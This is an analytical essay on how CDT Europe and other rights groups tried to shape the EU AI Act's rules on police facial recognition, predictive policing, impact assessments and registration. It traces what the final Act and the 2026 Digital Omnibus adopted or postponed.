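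Suppose 5,000 people march through a city and one of them sets fire to a car. If the police run every face on their video against an identity database, they get a list of people who attended a political protest, nearly all of whom they have no reason to suspect. It makes no difference to the marchers whether this happens during the march or the next morning. CDT Europe considered this use of facial recognition an unacceptable risk to human rights, and gave similar examples of police cataloguing the people who attend a mosque or scanning for undocumented migrants outside hospitals.

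Now suppose that a camera caught the arsonist's face. An officer cuts that face out of the video and compares it with a database of photographs. The software identifies no other marchers, although it does compare the arsonist with everyone in the database. CDT Europe would allow this search, but only under strict conditions:

- a judge authorises it in advance, after the police show good reasons to believe that this person committed a serious crime listed in the Act;
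- the police do not arrest anyone on the strength of a match alone;
- the suspect learns that the police used the software, and the defence receives the photograph, any alterations to it, the type of algorithm and its settings;
- the defence also learns which other people the software suggested and whether the police investigated them.

The last condition matters because face recognition can return several candidates. If the police looked only at the first of five, a defence lawyer could use that in court. Having to show a judge suspicion of a serious crime would also prevent police from using a targeted search to identify the leader of a peaceful protest.

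A third search is harder to classify. The police have a photograph of a known suspect and want to know whether he was at the march. They are looking for one person, but the software has to check every marcher against his photograph. Under CDT Europe's definitions this is closer to untargeted use, because a targeted search starts with a selected face and does not scan the crowd.

The office supported its case with evidence of errors and bias. Face recognition at London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2017 produced many false matches and led to a mistaken arrest, and some algorithms were 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and Black people than white men. Developers might reduce such errors, but the argument about the protest does not depend on them, because a more accurate system would give the police a more accurate list of marchers.

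CDT Europe was less consistent about what the Act should contain. It argued that timing made no difference, but then recommended that members of Parliament ban untargeted *real-time* identification in public spaces. It also wanted "remote" to mean generalised scanning, but that change alone would not have extended the ban to recordings. In the briefing, CDT Europe mentioned CDT's general call for a moratorium on targeted use, but recommended only legal safeguards. In the June bulletin, it called on the Council to include the moratorium. In August, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*, CDT Europe asked for strict regulation of anything short of mass surveillance. These positions are compatible only if the police cannot begin targeted use until the safeguards are in force. McGowan similarly said in the UN interview that the law must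 allow for prohibitions when there are not enough guardrails.

### How this compares with a full ban

EDRi and the coalition wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) in public spaces, which overlaps with CDT Europe's position more than the slogans suggest. The coalition's letter of May 2022 (Statewatch's copy) explained "remote" as "generalised surveillance", which is close to what CDT Europe meant by "untargeted". The table applies both positions to particular cases.

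| Use | CDT Europe | EDRi's full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police scan a whole march live | Ban | Ban |
| Police scan a recording of the whole march | Ban in its argument, unclear in its recommendations | Ban |
| Police search the crowd for one known suspect | Probably ban | Ban |
| Police identify one face cut from the recording | Suspend, then allow with safeguards | Probably ban |
| An officer photographs and identifies one person in the street | Suspend, then allow with safeguards | Outside the ban |
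| A supermarket scans its customers | Not covered in the briefing | Ban |

CDT Europe clearly asked for less than EDRi on identifying a single face. EDRi's guide counts face recognition on a protest video as remote and makes no exception for serious crimes. CDT Europe asked for more on street checks, because EDRi treats mobile face recognition by police as non-remote and leaves it outside the ban, though it warns that such checks can lead to racial profiling.

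The argument for a full ban is that no safeguard can repair the damage. Euronews' *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), an opinion article, addressed a proposed exception for finding people suspected or convicted of serious crimes. Police cannot search a public space for them without scanning everyone there, and people who know this will feel watched even if a judge has approved the search. EDRi made a similar argument, comparing any exception to drilling a hole in a bucket. This is convincing for cameras that scan a crowd, and CDT Europe agreed. It is much weaker for software that checks a single face from a recording, because the software need not examine anyone else in the street.

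A better practical reason to ban that search as well is that police can use the same software and recordings for both purposes, and outsiders will rarely know which search they ran. CDT Europe set no limit on the number of targeted searches, so an officer could in theory work through a crowd one face at a time. It relied on judges to prevent this, which would fail wherever they approved requests without much scrutiny. It also did not specify which databases the police could search.

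In return, the briefing's approach would let police identify the arsonist from the recording while leaving the other 4,999 marchers anonymous. That is a sensible compromise if courts do their job. The briefing's larger omission was private surveillance, as it covered only police and immigration authorities. The disagreement over identifying single faces probably mattered little in the 2023 negotiations, because both sides were trying to stop the governments from widening the exceptions for live scanning of crowds.

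## What did the Council, Parliament and the final Act adopt?

The governments got most of the police exceptions they wanted, though with more conditions than the Council had first proposed. Parliament secured new bans, a duty on some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, and rights to complain and to receive an explanation. Most of these provisions are narrower than the versions Parliament had voted for.

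Ceraulo and Reis set out the Council's and Parliament's opening positions in their summer 2023 bulletins. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the final wording of the articles and the 2026 changes.

| Demand | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification (RBI) | Ban on live police use, with wide exceptions | Full ban on live use; recordings only in narrow cases | Ban on live police use, with three exceptions; conditions on recordings |
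| Ban predictive policing | High-risk, no ban | Ban | Ban only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Ban emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | No ban | Ban in four settings; ban on sorting by sensitive traits | Emotion ban at work and in education; ban on inferring some traits |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | None | Deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, public services, credit scoring, some insurance |
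| Public register | Police and migration systems exempt | No such exemption | Police and migration entries hidden |
| Complaints and explanations | Limited complaint procedure | Both, plus a right to go to court | Both, in weaker form |
| No blanket national security exemption | Exemption | No exemption | Exemption for exclusive use |
| No self-classification | "Purely accessory" systems excluded | Provider assesses and notifies | Provider assesses, documents and registers |

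### Face recognition

The Act bans police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces, then allows it for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

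Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The Council had wanted to allow live identification for any offence with a sentence of at least five years, and for threats to critical infrastructure and health. It had also excluded border control areas from the definition of public space, and Recital 19 of the final Act keeps that exclusion.

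Police can use these exceptions only if their country passes a law permitting it, and each country may permit less than the Act does. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police may start using the system and request approval within 24 hours. Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system and report each use to two supervisory authorities. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking.

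Annex II does not list arson, so in the example of the car set on fire at a march, police could not scan the crowd live for the suspect unless the act also amounted to a listed offence such as sabotage.

The rules for recordings are looser. Under Article 26(10), police who search footage for a known suspect need approval from a court or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours afterwards. They need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Officers could therefore probably compare the arsonist's face from a video with a database without asking a judge, and the offence would not have to be serious. CDT Europe had wanted this kind of search to require a judge's prior approval and to be limited to a list of serious crimes.

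The same article forbids untargeted searches of recordings when the search has no link to a crime, a criminal case, a real threat of crime or a missing person. Cataloguing everyone at a peaceful protest would break that rule. It is less clear whether police could run facial recognition on all 5,000 faces because of one burnt car, since that search would be linked to an offence. The Act limits each use to what is strictly necessary, which counts against such a broad search, but the courts will have to decide.

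### Predictions, emotions and bodily traits

Article 5 bans predictive policing tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A tool that also considers a person's past offences is probably legal, as a high-risk system. The ban also covers only predictions about people, not software that predicts where burglaries will happen, so the Act does not address the coalition's objection that officers relying on biased records return to the same neighbourhoods.

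Parliament had voted to ban emotion recognition at work, in education, by police and at borders. The final Act bans it only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Employers may not use software to infer from workers' faces whether they are bored, but police may still use AI lie detectors under the high-risk rules. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, a status report that coalition members wrote before the deal, called a ban limited to those two settings "bizarre".

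The ban on biometric categorisation covers software that infers someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data. It does not list gender or disability, and it exempts categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The final Act includes Parliament's ban on building face recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV.

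### Who must assess, and what the public can see

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The requirement covers the high-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A benefits office must assess a tool that ranks claimants, but a private company that provides no public services need not assess one that ranks job applicants. Amnesty International had argued during the trilogues that the risks to rights are no less severe when a company uses the system, and gave the workplace as its example.

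The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them and how people will oversee it. It must also plan what to do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Parliament had wanted to give equality bodies, consumer agencies and others six weeks to comment, as Ceraulo and Reis reported, but Article 27 contains no consultation period. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an assessment by the provider. That weakens the assessment's purpose, which was to make the deployer examine its own circumstances.

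Public authorities must register their use of Annex III systems in an EU database, with a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment, but private deployers don't have to. An anti-poverty group could use the database to look up which benefits office uses which product.

The Act puts entries for police, migration, asylum and border control systems in a section of the EU database that is closed to the public. The section covers biometric systems used in those areas and the uses listed in points 6 and 7 of Annex III. Only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read the entries, which omit the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment and the description of the system's data and logic. The Council had originally wanted to exempt these systems from registration. The closed section is a compromise that helps regulators but not journalists or defence lawyers.

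### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, so campaign groups can complain in their own name, as the coalition had asked. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate each one. The negotiators left out Parliament's proposed right to challenge the authority's decision in court, although remedies under other laws remain available.

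Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 26(11) also requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system. A claimant whose payments stop after a high risk score should learn that software was involved and be able to ask why they stopped. EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, and the police follow separate notice rules, which allow them to withhold information in some cases.

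### National security and self-classification

The Council prevailed on national security. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including when a private contractor uses them. Because the exemption requires exclusive use for these purposes, the Act still applies if police use the same software in an ordinary criminal investigation. But the Act does not define national security, which was one of the coalition's main objections to the exemption. Parliament and the Commission had offered a compromise during the trilogues. Amnesty International, relying on media reports, said that most governments, notably France and Germany, were blocking it.

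On self-classification the result was more mixed. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and its purpose meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

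Any system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Software that only files benefit applications by date could be exempt from the high-risk rules, but a tool that ranks claimants could not. The profiling clause removes much of the danger the coalition had described, but a faulty summary of someone's file can still affect a decision.

The provider judges whether its system meets a condition. It must record its reasons and register the system, but it does not have to notify an authority for review, which Parliament's version required. In July 2023, Ceraulo and Reis reported that some governments were interested in Parliament's approach if they could drop the notification or add fixed criteria. The final Act does both. An authority that suspects misclassification can investigate, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

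### Why governments and companies resisted

The exceptions for live face recognition reflect the governments' main argument, that a camera might find a kidnapped child or a terrorist suspect faster than officers could. The Act also reflects their argument for secrecy by protecting "sensitive operational data", meaning information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. This is a good reason to hide where and when police use a system, but a weak reason to hide that a police force uses a type of software at all.

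The governments could cite the EU treaty, which makes national security the responsibility of each member state. The Council and the Commission also opposed the coalition's proposed ban on exporting prohibited systems, arguing that such a rule belonged in EU export law.

Companies mostly objected to the cost. In an open letter of June 2023, more than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens and Renault, warned that Parliament's text would impose disproportionate compliance costs and damage competitiveness. The signatories were mainly concerned with generative AI, not police or benefits software. Ceraulo and Reis wrote that Parliament and the Council also feared the strict requirements would deter innovation, but that their positions converged only on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new systems under supervision.

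The coalition understated the case for some kind of filter in Article 6. Annex III covers broad areas such as recruitment, and under the Commission's version a program that did little more than put CVs into a standard format could have needed the full set of checks. Letting the provider apply the filter with no outside review was harder to justify.

### How rights groups judged the deal

Amnesty International warned that the December 2023 deal set a devastating global precedent by failing to ban mass surveillance in public. EDRi concluded in April 2024 that the Act did not set a gold standard for human rights. CDT Europe was milder. Its counsel, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, called the Act "a mixed bag" in March 2024, when Parliament approved the final text. CDT Europe had never asked for the full ban on remote biometric identification, so its absence was a smaller setback for the organisation.

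### Did the coalition change the law?

Ceraulo and Reis credited "extensive pressure from civil society" for Parliament's longer high-risk list, and a month later they used the same phrase about the FRIA. CDT Europe had an interest in that conclusion because it had taken part in the campaign. The account is plausible for the FRIA. The Commission's proposal did not include one, rights groups asked for one from November 2021, and Parliament added a similar duty in June 2023. The Council, whose own text lacked it, then accepted a narrower version. But this order of events does not show that members of Parliament acted because of the campaign. Amendments copied from the coalition's drafts, or negotiators' own accounts of what persuaded them, would be better evidence.

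Parliament had added to the high-risk list border surveillance, migration forecasts, systems meant to influence voters, and the recommendation systems of very large online platforms. The final list includes systems meant to influence voters, but not the forecasts or the recommendation systems. It also includes life and health insurance, which the Council had added. The coalition had asked for insurance to be listed in 2021, so one of its requests entered the law through the institution it usually opposed. The governments may have accepted the coalition's arguments, or they may have had their own reasons.

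The EU's data protection authorities also called for a general ban on automated recognition of people's features in public spaces. They did so in June 2021, five months before the coalition's first large statement, and their opinion may have influenced Parliament as much as any open letter did.

The coalition's account of its defeats needs the same caution. Amnesty International blamed corporate lobbying for the change to Article 6 but offered no evidence in its status report. Companies had a clear interest in the change, but so did governments that wanted fewer obligations for their own agencies. Most likely, the rights groups helped put the FRIA on Parliament's agenda and had much less effect on the Council, which conceded least on policing and national security.

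### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025, before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, CDT Europe co-drafted a letter urging the Commission to resist pressure to delay the Act. McGowan had left CDT Europe by then. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November, and civil society groups sent another letter in April 2026, during negotiations on the amendments. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council did so on 29 June.

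The amendments postpone the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated.

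The delay covers the FRIA, the notice to affected people, the conditions on searching recordings and the self-classification test. The articles on the register and on explanations have formally applied since August 2026, but both depend on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not yet apply. People will probably get little use from either article before December 2027. The right to complain is already useful against banned practices.

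Under Article 111, systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin need not comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that starts using a ranking tool in 2027 could therefore use it on claimants for about three years without a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

The Omnibus made few changes to the substance of these provisions. Deployers may now reuse parts of a data protection assessment in their FRIA. The legislators kept registration for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, which the Commission had proposed to end. They reduced the details required, and EU law now describes such registration as "crucial" for public accountability. The national security exemption and the existing bans did not change. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI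 systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to conditions on when providers are responsible.

Critics of regulation were not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed its requirements. She is largely right that the obligations remain, but sixteen more months without a right to notice is a substantive change for a person whom an algorithm has ranked.
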